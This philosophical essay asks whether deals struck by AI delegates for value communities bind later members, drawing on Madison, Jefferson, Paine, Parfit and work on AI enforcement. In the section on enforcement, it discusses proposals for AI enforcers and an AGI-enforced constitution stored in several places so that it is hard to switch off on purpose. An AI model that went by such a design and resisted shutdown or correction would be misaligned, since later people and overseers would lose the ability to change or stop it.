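# Binding a community's future members to deals made by its AI delegate

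## What an AI delegate's deal binds, and how a community changes afterwards

A value community is a group of people united by a shared moral, religious or political value, such as a church or a conservation movement. The community can outlive all its current members. An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates and agrees to terms for a person or group. If a delegate makes a long-lasting deal for a value community, the people who approved it will eventually change their minds, leave or die, while the terms continue. Whose values, then, should the delegate bargain for, and when does its deal bind later members?

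Treaties, constitutions and church settlements have raised versions of both questions for centuries. AI could make these questions much more common by making bargaining easier. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make it easier to find out what people want and to enforce contracts, but they say the net effect on welfare still has to be settled empirically. (The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were easy enough, private parties could settle many of their conflicts without a regulator.) AI could also make deals last far longer than they do now. The extreme case is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse.

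### Trading across moral views

Many of the deals that value communities might want are moral trades. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) uses the term for trades that are possible because the parties' moral views differ. In its opening example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, eats meat because it is a bit more convenient, and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will start giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets more of what they care about.

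Ord formalizes this by scoring each available option with a pair of numbers (c₁, c₂), where c₁ is how choiceworthy the option is on the first party's moral view and c₂ is how choiceworthy it is on the second's. The default option, which is what happens if nobody trades, has scores (d₁, d₂). Both parties count a freely made trade as a gain only if c₁ > d₁ and c₂ > d₂.

Both scores depend on the parties' views when they trade. If Paul comes to believe that animals matter, he would give up meat anyway, and Victoria would get nothing from the deal. She needs what Ord calls *counterfactual trust*, which is confidence that the other side would not have done its part without the deal. He distinguishes this from *factual trust*, confidence that the other side is doing its part, which receipts or money in escrow can support. He argues that contract law seems unable to provide counterfactual trust,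 and that long deals make the problem worse because it is hard to predict what someone would be doing many years from now without the trade.

Victoria and Paul can accept this because either can end the arrangement at any time, releasing them both. Communities may want one that is much more binding.

### Communities A and B

Suppose community A has 600 members and wants a distant resource, such as a moon, left untouched. Community B has 400 members and wants to settle it. A also holds a veto over projects that B would like to build nearby. Their delegates agree that A will give up the veto at once and that, in return, 60% of the resource will stay untouched permanently. By year 40, A has 300 members and B has 700. A's share of the combined membership has fallen from 60% to 30%, but 60% of the resource is still protected.

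A performs its whole side of the deal on the first day, while B owes permanent restraint. By year 40, B has had four decades of building nearby, and what remains of the deal is almost entirely a burden to it. B therefore has the stronger reason to break the deal, and A, with nothing left to withhold, depends on enforcement.

The people on each side have changed too. *Present members* are those who belong to a community when the deal is made. *Later members* are those who belong to it afterwards, including present members whose values have since changed. In year 40, a promise made by 400 people restricts all 700 people in B, at least 300 of whom did not belong to B at the signing.

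A lost half its members through *value drift*, which is any change in what a community's members value, whether good or bad. It can happen in three ways. Members may change their minds on reflection, as when someone in A thinks harder about why an empty moon should matter and decides that it doesn't. B's campaigners, a friend, or even the delegate, if it talks to them often enough, may persuade them. Members may also die or leave while newcomers with other values take their places.

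The same headcounts could result from two different histories. In one, 300 people switched from A to B after an argument convinced them. These newcomers approved the deal as members of A and now bear its burdens as members of B. In the other, nobody switched. A had 300 more deaths than births, B had 300 more births than deaths, and B's newcomers never had a say in the deal. A complaint against the deal sounds rather different in the two cases.

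Very long lives would largely remove generational replacement as a source of drift in A, though A could still take in new people. Its members would continue to reflect and persuade one another, and they would have centuries to change their minds. A deal could therefore still end up binding people who no longer believe in it.

### Who wants out

Suppose that only A's values drift. In year 40 its members no longer care whether the moon stays empty, and B still wants to settle it. The restriction is a large loss to B and benefits no living member of A. A can waive it, probably in return for something. Drift can also leave A with a loss it cannot undo. If its later members come to care about the land close to home, they can offer B the whole moon, but that land will already have forty years of building on it.

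If only B's values drift, B may come to share A's old view of the moon, and then keeping its promise requires no sacrifice. But B's later members may also lose interest in the nearby projects their predecessors badly wanted, or come to see settling the entire moon as a duty. In either case, B wants to cancel the deal, while A, which has already done everything it promised, wants it kept. Whether the deal is kept or cancelled, one community gets less than it has some claim to. Most of the argument over binding later members is about such disputes.

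Both communities may drift, sometimes into new conflict and sometimes to a point where neither wants the deal any more. In the second case, the later members of both sides can cancel the deal by agreement, as Victoria and Paul could, unless the mechanism that enforces it cannot be turned off.

The communities' relative sizes can also change while their views stay the same. If A's remaining 300 members still want the moon untouched and B's 700 still want it settled, B now has an obvious complaint about the 60%.

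### Enforcement that outlives its makers

Most agreements today weaken with age because the people and institutions that enforce them lose interest or power. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes several ways advanced AI might change that. Its main case is a deal between great powers, such as the United States and China, to share future resources, which it argues must be made early or not at all. The mechanisms apply to value communities with little change.

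One is the self-commitment device, in which a party hands some of its own power to an AI system that will enforce the terms even against that party's later wishes. B might give such a system control over valuable equipment, with instructions to disable it if B starts building in the protected 60%. A related device retaliates against the other side's violations, even when retaliation no longer serves any purpose, like the Cold War "Dead Hand" system for nuclear launch but with responses in proportion to the offence. The weakness is that A has to know that B's device does what B claims, and Forethought accepts that this could be difficult to verify.

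The parties could instead build an enforcer together, a third force strong enough to deter either side and controlled by AI systems bound to the terms. The problem with human versions of this idea is that whoever captures the enforcer wins everything. Forethought replies that jointly designed AI systems could in principle have motives that are tamper-proof and easy to verify. But it describes these mechanisms as untested, and is fairly unsure whether a high-stakes deal of this kind would be possible, though more hopeful than not.

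Automated arbitration is meant to settle disputes about what a deal's terms mean. After forty years, people may well disagree about whether an orbiting telescope leaves a moon "untouched". In Forethought's version, the parties choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, fix the wording of the question and the date in advance, and agree on tests of fairness that the model must pass. The model can then rule for either side or nullify the deal. Courts would still have a role. In his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier favours AI agents that bargain for individuals, but he still wants a state to enforce contracts.

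The most durable design proposed is an AI-enforced constitution. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* lists such institutions among events that its author thinks are likely enough to be worth steering, though the author is not very confident that they will happen. The founders would align an AGI (an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) so that it understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. They would give it the power to do so and store copies of it in several places. The copies would make the enforcer hard to destroy by accident, but also hard to switch off on purpose.

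Mutual cancellation can fail because, in year 40, A and B may both want to end the deal but face an enforcer whose only goal is to carry out the text of year 0. The obvious fix is a release clause that lets the two communities end enforcement jointly. But someone must have the authority to consent for A, and B has a motive to fill A with its own sympathisers until A votes for release.

Forethought suggests a different safeguard, a clause that voids the deal if an agreed future model finds that it was poorly conceived, meaning that a party misjudged the terms given what was knowable at the time. This clause would not help a community that judged well at the signing but changed its values later. For changing values, Forethought suggests staged renegotiation, where a first deal covers only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, but A would already have lost its veto by the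 time of those later talks.

### What delegates can do now

Nobody has yet shown that an AI delegate can bargain well for a whole community over decades. The existing evidence covers individuals and short games. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people, in 81 groups of three, play three bargaining games with coloured chips. Each player had private values for the colours. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as 7 red chips for 3 green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Each game ended after nine turns, and the players kept what they had gained.

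In each game, all three players had access to the same kind of AI help. The three kinds came in random order, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash powered them all. The *Advisor* recommended a move that the player could accept or edit. The *Coach* commented on a move that the player had already drafted. The *Delegate* made the move itself, and the player had no veto. On every turn, players could ignore the AI and act for themselves.

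When asked which they would use again, 44% of participants chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none of them. Yet the estimated improvement in group results was largest with the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a fraction of the most it could have achieved. Groups without AI reached 0.537, and access to the Delegate added 0.084 (p = .033). Because the team compared three kinds of help with the same baseline, it also corrected for multiple tests, which raised the p-value to .10, so the added gain is only suggestive. Advisor access added 0.006 and Coach access 0.026, neither distinguishable from zero.

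Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players who asked the Advisor for a proposal rewrote it 29% of the time, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it, and only about three in ten changed an offer after hearing from the Coach. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment's design may also have contributed to the gap. Players had 60 seconds per turn and the model took about ten of them, a delay that mattered most when a person still had to read and decide. The comparison groups also came from an earlier study.

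The experiment leaves out nearly all the difficulties a community like A would face. Each delegate served one person, the experimenters assigned the players' values so they couldn't drift, and the session took about an hour. The preference for the Advisor may be more informative here, since few people chose the mode that gave them no veto, even with an average bonus of only $4.50 at stake.

AI delegates that negotiate long-term deals for groups are still only a proposal. Such a delegate would have to interview the members, work out where they disagree, and return to them whenever a term mattered and their wishes were unclear. Companion charter-analysis software could read a draft agreement and forecast how its rules would work as power shifted, or how someone might abuse them. If A and B had run such a check before signing, it might have shown that their deal has no provision for A shrinking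 by half.

Krier's essay comes closest to a group delegate with its "bargaining clubs", in which homeowners each privately enter the lowest payment they would accept from a developer and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Pooling moral convictions for an indefinite future is much harder than pooling prices for one sale. Krier also holds that an agent's alignment should follow its principal's own evolution, and Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, imagines agents that continuously align to people's preferences. Such a delegate can keep up with A as A changes, but the deal it signed in year 0 stays the same, so the delegate's builders have to decide at the outset whom it serves.

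There are four main answers. The delegate could serve A's 600 present members, on the view that their agreement also binds later members, much as a government's signature binds its successors. It could serve present members for their own time only, on the view that they have no right to commit people who never agreed. It could bargain for *idealized members*, A's members as they would be if better informed and after careful reflection. Or it could bargain for *projected members*, the members A is forecast to have at a later date, which here would mean bargaining in year 0 for the 300 people of year 40.

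## The case for letting present members bind later ones

A classic argument for holding newcomers to a community's earlier promises starts from the fact that they usually inherit things earlier members built or bought. Thomas Jefferson had proposed that every act of a society should lapse after nineteen years, arguing that a living generation can bind only itself. James Madison, one of the main framers of the US Constitution, replied in February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one but doubted that it suited human affairs.

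He sorted a society's acts into its constitution, laws with stipulations that the legislature cannot revoke at will, and ordinary laws. He raised practical objections to an expiry date for constitutions. A government remade so often would lose the respect that comes with age, breed factions, and risk a gap with no government. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and property would lose value as each deadline approached. He thought Jefferson's rule needed exceptions for the irrevocable stipulations, in theory as well as in practice. These stipulations are the closest match to the deal between A and B.

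### Madison's account between the dead and the living

Madison argued that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, the gift covers only the earth in its natural state. In his view, people who benefit from improvements made by the dead take on an obligation, which they can meet only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to those improvements. Similarly, a country that borrows to repel a conquest spares many later generations its evils, and may need more than nineteen years to repay the loan.

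Madison's test was that the burdens passed on must not exceed the advances that came with them, and he admitted that few of the burdens nations had inherited would pass it. He even said he would be pleased to see Congress proclaim Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust or unnecessary burdens.

By year 40, B's members have forty years of nearby building that A's veto could have prevented. They received this benefit first, and in return they may not settle 60% of the moon. On Madison's reasoning, A's claim must rest on the nearby projects, because nobody has improved the moon. Apart from what they owe for the building, B's later members have as good a title to the moon as anyone.

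It is hard to say whether a deal benefits a community overall when its later members may value the gains and losses differently. In Madison's examples, the generations roughly agree on what counts as a gain, since few people at any date want to be conquered. But suppose B's present members value the nearby projects at 100 and put the loss from leaving most of the moon alone at 40. They have made a good bargain. If B's later members value the projects at 20 and put the loss at 90, they inherit a bad bargain by their own reckoning, though nobody misjudged anything. A defender can say that a deal's fairness is settled when the parties agree to it, as with any purchase. That answer is weaker here because the later members who bear the restriction are not the people who agreed to it.

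Madison also argued that people tacitly assent to established laws unless they show positive dissent, and that majority rule itself depends on this assent. In his view, a majority has no natural right to bind a minority, but gets that right from an earlier agreement that, in strict theory, everyone had to accept. If silence can never count as assent, people born later haven't accepted majority rule, and society would need either a unanimous vote on every law or each newcomer's express agreement to the rule. So B's 700 members can't simply reject tacit assent and then vote to cancel the deal, because they would need tacit assent to bind the dissenters among themselves. But the argument is much weaker against newcomers who object openly from the start.

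### Constraints that let a group act

The legal theorist Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a constitutional convention can pre-empt later generations' consent if government is supposed to rest on consent. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, summarizes Holmes's main answer. People can't act as a group until they have settled on a way to make decisions, and they can't decide anything else if they are always disputing that procedure. Founders who entrench a procedure, making it harder to change than an ordinary decision, therefore enable later generations to act as a group.

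A's 300 remaining members may need this, because a rule from year 0 can settle who has authority to sell B a release from the deal.

The argument applies less easily to the 60% clause because, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected, precommitment rules out particular decisions, whereas a decision procedure leaves open what a group will decide. A defender can reply that a group also needs the power to make lasting promises. A gave up its veto because B could offer restraint that would still hold in year 40. If B could not bind its later members, A would have had good reason to keep the veto, and neither B's present nor later members would have the nearby projects.

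Precommitment means deliberately limiting one's own later choices. The standard illustration is Ulysses. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In a passage that the political theorist Jon Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza compares Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. Spinoza adds that Ulysses thanked his crew afterwards.

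The Ulysses story is persuasive because he is calm when he gives the order and knows he will be out of his mind when he tries to countermand it. The crew also follow exact instructions and add no judgement. Value drift is often different. Someone in A who thinks for years about empty moons and concludes that they don't matter is not out of their mind, and may never be grateful for having been bound. Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that because people keep revising their values and plans, long commitments in general serve older values at the expense of updated ones. She regards this fickleness as a valuable feature of persons, though one in tension with other moral interests.

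Kis thinks that people who disagree with one another have reason to commit to whichever procedure is most likely to produce correct decisions, even if they are all rational throughout. This argument works well enough for his subjects, representative government and judicial review. It helps A and B less, because they disagree about what a correct decision on the moon would be.

### Deals that have to come early

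Waiting for later members to decide for themselves can also mean missing deals that are available only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. An insurer will cover a house against lightning only before the strike. Forethought applies this reasoning to the United States and China before an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own progress.

Suppose each country has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Forethought assumes that both value resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. With utility log₁₀(r), 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0. An even gamble between them is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal that guarantees each country 5,000 units gives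 it fifty times that amount.

Each country should accept any guarantee above 100 units, which leaves 9,800 of the 10,000 to bargain over. This surplus shrinks as the odds become more lopsided. If the US has probability p of winning, the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units to the US and 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ to China, and the surplus is 10,000 minus the sum of these two amounts.

| Chance that the US wins | Certain amount the US would accept | Certain amount China would accept | Surplus |
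|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Once its chance of winning passes about 92.5%, the US would rather gamble than split the resources evenly. Waiting also reduces the surplus on average, whatever the starting odds. If both sides are using all the evidence they share, neither can expect new evidence to favour it, or it would already have changed its estimate. The odds may move either way, but the surplus falls faster as they become more lopsided, so a move away from even odds loses more than an equal move towards them gains. For example, if the odds start even and new evidence moves the US's chance of winning to either 90% or 10%, the surplus falls from 9,800 to 6,016.

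This argument depends on the deal binding whichever side later pulls ahead. That side's later members can truthfully say that they would be richer without the deal, but if that were enough to release them, it would have insured nobody. Suppose that in year 0 neither A nor B knew which would grow. The fixed 60% then protected A in case it became the smaller community, and B's members who want to leave the deal in year 40 seem rather like homeowners who want their premiums back because their house never burned down. The comparison is weaker for newcomers, who never agreed to the deal.

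The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If the two countries valued every unit equally, the even gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, and a guaranteed 5,000 would be no improvement. Forethought notes that impartial moral values may be closer to this linear pattern. A community that cares as much about the last untouched acre as about the first would gain little from a guaranteed share.

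Such communities can still gain from early deals of another kind. In one of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben agree that a certain moral theory has a 10% chance of being correct. Ava thinks that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is, while Ben values them equally either way. Each will have 50 units in either case. They agree that Ben will give Ava his 50 units if the theory proves correct, and that she will give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. They have to make the deal before they know whether the theory is correct, because afterward one of them would only lose by trading.

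In both examples the odds or the facts change while everyone's values stay the same. If Ava came to reject the values behind her bet, the arithmetic would still show that it had been a good bet, but not whether the person she had become should pay. Forethought worries that people will make such deals before they are wise enough, and suggests that society might cap what anyone can stake at, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A cap would limit how much later members could lose, but it would not settle whether they owe it.

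### The Russian who gives away his land

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a case of precommitment in which the only thing that goes wrong is a change of values. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. The young man wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks her to consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

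On the usual view, the person to whom the wife made her promise can release her from it, and that person seems to be the husband who is now asking. Parfit accepts that most people think so, whatever the promise says. Similarly, if a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later contrary order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Ulysses is an exception because the Sirens' song clouds his judgement, and the husband has no such impairment.

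So Parfit argues that if the wife still feels bound, she must believe she made her promise to someone other than the middle-aged landowner. On Parfit's view, a person's identity over time consists largely in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can weaken by degrees. She can regard the socialist she married as gone, like a dead man whose children she had promised to help. The landowner is only his later self and can't release her on his behalf.

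This settles whether the older man can release his wife from her promise, but it raises the question of whether the younger man had the authority to give away the land. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that if the landowner is a different self, the young man signed away land that someone else was going to inherit. Parfit himself sees some force in the idea that people can bind only their present selves. If the two men are the same self, however, the older one can release his wife. Beck adds that the truth may lie in between, since the husband keeps many of his memories and traits, and so keeps some entitlement to release her. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, which on Parfit's view weakens her promise.

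The objection applies differently to the two halves of the deal between A and B. A's present members held the veto and gave it up on the first day, as if the Russian had already owned his land and given it away while he was still a socialist. B promised restraint over something that its later members would otherwise control, which is much closer to giving away an inheritance before it arrives.

Parfit's case also shows why the deal should specify who B owes its restraint to. A person can ask for a promise to "you, and all of your later selves", and A could ask for one to its present and later members. Later members would then have a clear claim to the protection, and the wording could let them waive it. If B made its promise to the original 600 alone, eventually nobody might be left who could release B, even if no one in A still cared about the moon.

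The idea of successive selves is less strange for a community than for a marriage. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit compares a person's survival to that of a nation, which can be unclear after an event like the Norman Conquest. A community that has replaced half its members and dropped its founding value is connected to its past only to a degree, and on his account its old commitments may plausibly weaken to match, though he doesn't claim they must. He allows that it perhaps makes sense to think we inherit our parents' commitments, but says most people don't think their own commitments bind their children. Defenders of the deal are therefore better off relying on what later members received than on a claim that B is still the same community.

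### Binding oneself or binding other people

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster suggested that independent central banks and regular elections could be seen as ways for a democracy to bind itself. In *Ulises revisitado*, he concedes that he took the idea more seriously than it deserved. He cites the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this goes too far but is probably nearer the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

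The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from moving troops to within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had threatened the assembly with troops in 1789, and he had no part in writing the restriction. Elster imagines a constituent assembly in which 51% favour property rights but expect to lose their majority, so they require a 67% vote for any change while they still can.

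B's 400 present members did bind themselves, since they had to leave the moon alone for as long as they lived. But the moon is distant, and if B can't reach it for decades, they gave up very little. They got the nearby projects at once and left most of the sacrifice to later members, who had no say, which is close to what Elster describes.

He gives another reason why a society can't bind itself as Ulysses did. Ulysses had a crew to keep him tied, but apart from international institutions such as the IMF, a society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its commitments, and its members can always act outside the constitution. An AI enforcer of the kind Forethought describes could fill that role. It would make B's promise more credible, and it would also stop later members from breaking a rule they can no longer bear, which they have always been able to do.

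Defenders answer the charge that constitutions bind other people partly by pointing to cases of self-binding. Elster himself counts the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which created a constitutional court with the power to strike down parliament's own laws. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, offers a stronger reply. He agrees that the Ulysses comparison fails, because Ulysses was already a captain with an obedient crew, while a people without any decision rules can't issue orders to itself. But he points out that the powerful often have good reasons to bind themselves. For example, a government that credibly commits to repaying its loans can borrow at relatively low interest.

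On this view, B made its promise in exchange for the nearby projects. Its present members bound later ones, but the later members inherited the projects, along with a reputation for keeping promises that they can use in deals of their own. This is a fairly good answer for later members who value the projects more than what the restriction takes from them. But others in B may never have wanted the projects and may think they have a duty to settle the whole moon. All they get from the deal is the reputation, and it is hard to see how that could be worth 60% of a moon to them.

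## The case against binding later generations

Anyone born into B after the signing can object that they never agreed to leave the moon alone. The dead-hand objection generalizes this complaint, holding that the living cannot rightly be governed by people now gone or by values now abandoned.

The best-known statement of the case against binding later generations is Jefferson's letter to Madison, written from Paris on 6 September 1789, which prompted Madison's reply. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls much of the letter commonplace, since writers on natural law had treated the earth as humanity's common stock for at least a century. Jefferson went further and used mortality tables to calculate when a generation's commitments run out.

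### Where the nineteen years come from

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson starts from a premise he considers self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces without using it up. He argues that a landowner's right ends at death, when the land returns to society, and that heirs or creditors receive it only if society's laws give it to them. If a man had a natural right to burden his land with debts, he could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead.

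Jefferson extends this from one owner to everyone, arguing that a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights. He imagines a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they can commit themselves and their land for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for one. The next generation receives the land free of the earlier generation's debts. An heir may have to pay his father's debts because the law of the country requires it, but no such law governs two successive generations. In Jefferson's view, they relate to each other as independent nations do.

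Real generations overlap, so Jefferson needs a different end point. He chooses the date by which most of the adults alive at the signing will have died. From the naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people died, he models a society with that many births a year and a constant population of 617,703, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years. Half of the whole population, including children, would be dead in 24 years and 8 months. He concludes that no debt, law or constitution can validly last longer than 19 years. He also proposes protecting copyrights and inventions for 19 years, partly to get Americans used to the number.

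Longer lives would make the term much longer. In a population of constant size where everyone dies at age L, half of the adults at any moment will be dead after (L − 21)/2 years. That is 17 years if everyone dies at 55, which is close to Jefferson's figure. It is 32 years if they die at 85 and about 490 if they die at 1,000, and the term would never end if nobody died.

The premise would still hold after this change, but it would protect much less against value drift. Jefferson lets people bind themselves for life, so his rule doesn't protect someone who has merely changed their mind, even if they changed it centuries ago.

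### Paine on laws that nobody can repeal

Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, knew Jefferson in Paris. *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Conner, 2025) describes them discussing the new US Constitution there with the Marquis de Lafayette in early 1788. Paine made his most famous attack on the idea that one generation can bind later ones in 1791, in a reply to Edmund Burke, the British politician who had condemned the French Revolution. Burke relied on declarations in which Parliament, after the revolution of 1688, had submitted the English people and their descendants to William and Mary "for ever".

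In *The Rights of Man*, Paine accepts that the English Parliament of 1688 could act for the people who had delegated power to it, but he denies that it had any power over people not yet born, who could not have delegated anything. He adds that in England neither a parent nor Parliament could control even one person's freedom past the age of 21, so it is hard to see how Parliament could control everyone's freedom forever.

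Yet laws do outlive the people who make them. Paine argues that an old law draws its force from the consent of the living, who could repeal it and don't. Like Madison, he treats silence as assent. But silence shows assent only if people could have chosen otherwise, so a clause that permanently forbids repeal removes the only source of authority it could have had. Staying in the deal is therefore some evidence that B's later members accept it if they are free to leave, but no evidence if an AI enforcer that nobody can switch off compels them to stay.

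Jefferson argued that a law with an expiry date is easier to control than one that people have to repeal, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law alive after most people have turned against it. A delegate that could consult all 700 members of B would remove some of these obstacles, but the members would then depend on the delegate to ask them whether to end a deal.

Paine also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone dying. Circumstances and opinions change, he says, and what one age thinks right another may think wrong. When that happens, he wants the living to decide. This comes closer to addressing value drift than Jefferson's arithmetic does, but Paine still assumes that the old opinion belonged to someone else. His argument doesn't cover a case where the people who made the promise are all still alive and have changed their minds.

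### Later members who disagree in good faith

Defenders of constitutions have often argued that a community binds itself for its own good. In 1871 the US senator John Stockton called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments" (quoted in Rothwell 2025, *Ulysses Rebound*). Jeremy Waldron rejects this view in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). He argues that binding a group is unlike tying Ulysses to the mast, because the later members whom a rule restrains usually disagree with it in good faith.

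As Kis reconstructs the argument, Waldron grants that communities sometimes panic. But panics pass, and a compulsory delay before the final vote would deal with them without taking the decision away from the majority. He also thinks it presumptuous for founders to assume that later majorities will prey on minorities. Founders should expect later citizens to argue about justice and the common good, much as the founders do themselves.

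Ulysses can disown in advance what he will want when he hears the Sirens, but a community has no comparable way to tell its true opinion from a false one. Only the number of people who hold each view changes between the founding and a later vote. If 500 of B's 700 members in year 40 sincerely believe that they should settle the whole moon, there is no reason to dismiss their view as temporary madness and treat the view of the 400 members in year 0 as B's real opinion.

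Waldron's other objection is that judges, unlike Ulysses' crew, have to interpret abstract principles and so exercise their own judgement. An AI arbitrator deciding whether a telescope leaves the moon "untouched" would have to do the same. Kis replies that this argument would also count against representative democracy, which Waldron accepts as a form of self-government, because elected representatives use their own judgement too and may vote against what most citizens want. The reply matters for A and B because an AI delegate with any discretion over terms is more like a representative than like Ulysses' crew. If independent judgement were enough to make a decision someone else's, the deal might not have bound even the present members.

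Rothwell challenges an assumption she finds on both sides of the debate, that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. She thinks people often can't control whether they are committed. If so, B's newcomers might have commitments they never chose, but a defender of the deal would still have to show that leaving the moon alone is one of them.

Waldron argues convincingly against the claim that earlier members may overrule later ones because they know better. His argument has much less force against a promise made to another party. A wanted an empty moon and had no interest in protecting B from its own weakness.

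### Generations with no dividing date

A more basic objection to Jefferson is that generations overlap. B gains and loses members all the time, so there is no single day when one generation hands the community to the next. B's newcomers also share homes, budgets and decisions with the people who signed, so no border separates the two groups as it can separate two nations.

Jefferson's rule is meant to protect later generations by ending an agreement after about 19 years, when a majority of the signers have died, but it treats individuals strangely. Someone who comes of age a year after the signing spends the next 18 years under terms they never approved. The rule then releases the surviving signers, about half of the original group, from a promise they made themselves. If a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, it is unclear why the nineteenth year should matter so much,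 since most members' circumstances don't change when the term ends.

Majority rule might supply the missing step. In the reply Conner quotes, Madison takes Jefferson to be assuming that a majority's will binds the whole society. In a population of constant size, the surviving signers remain a majority of adults for about 19 years, so on this assumption they can bind newcomers during that time, as any majority binds a minority.

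But value communities grow and shrink. If B has 700 members, newcomers are the majority once more than 50 of the original 400 have died or left, long before half of the originals have gone. If 300 of A's 600 members die and nobody joins, half of the signers are gone, but every remaining member approved the deal. So a rule based on the number of dead signers could free A, whose members all agreed to the deal, and continue to bind B, most of whose members did not.

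In *Dissertations on Government* (1786), Paine had already suggested a way round the missing date. He observes that generations begin and end every day, and proposes treating each public act as though a generation began with it. The act could then last for the typical span between coming of age and natural death, which he puts at about thirty years. Some people would die sooner and others would live longer, but he thinks the average is equally fair to every generation.

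This is a sensible convention, rather like setting a single age of adulthood although nobody matures overnight. Accepting it means giving up Jefferson's stronger claim that commitments expire by nature on a date that anyone can calculate. The underlying complaint survives, since a person born in year 39 had no say in the deal, whichever generation we put them in. (Children raised in a community and members who want to leave may have further claims of their own.)

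### Benefits meant for later people

Letting each generation undo earlier commitments can also hurt the later generations it is supposed to free. For example, Jefferson thought the living could undo gifts of land made in perpetuity to hospitals and colleges. Such gifts are meant to serve people not yet born. If each generation may redirect them, one generation can spend a hospital's endowment and leave its successors without the hospital.

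A community that can't bind later members also has trouble borrowing for their benefit, as Madison's example of a war debt suggested. In November 1786, Paine argued that Pennsylvania could not issue paper notes as credit, because the assembly that issued them could not oblige later assemblies to redeem them or accept them for taxes. The state had just revoked a bank's charter, and Paine thought this set a precedent for any assembly to undo what another had done. Jefferson welcomed some of this limit on borrowing, since governments that can't borrow for long will find it harder to fight wars. That is a good reply about wars, but it doesn't address borrowing for the hospital.

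Usufruct, the right to use the earth without using it up, should give later people some protection against an earlier generation ruining it. It helps less on the moon, where A and B disagree about whether settlement counts as using it up. A permanent ban, if it holds, stops people in year 80 from settling the protected part, but if B settles the whole moon in year 40, they cannot choose an untouched one. Freeing B for the sake of the living may therefore take a choice away from later people.

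### When the other side has already performed

A constitution mainly governs the people who can change it, so they bear most of the consequences if they repeal a clause. Withdrawing from a deal with another community also affects that community, which in this case has already given up its veto.

Paine distinguished laws from contracts in 1786, when he defended the Bank of North America after Pennsylvania's assembly had repealed its charter. He argued that a law has only one party, the public, which can change it as experience suggests. A contract has two parties, and because neither could have made it alone, neither can dissolve it alone. In his view, the assembly had signed as the state's agent, and a new assembly that cancelled the contract was like a servant "attempting to free his Master". If every election wiped out past contracts, he argued, it would be as though last year's public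 had died and a new one had taken its place.

Yet Paine did not think contracts could last forever either. He thought a later generation could alter or set aside a contract it had no part in making, but the generation that made it could not use its successors' freedom as an excuse to break it early. Applied to B, his thirty-year limit would hold the signers to their promise but probably let the members of year 40 reconsider.

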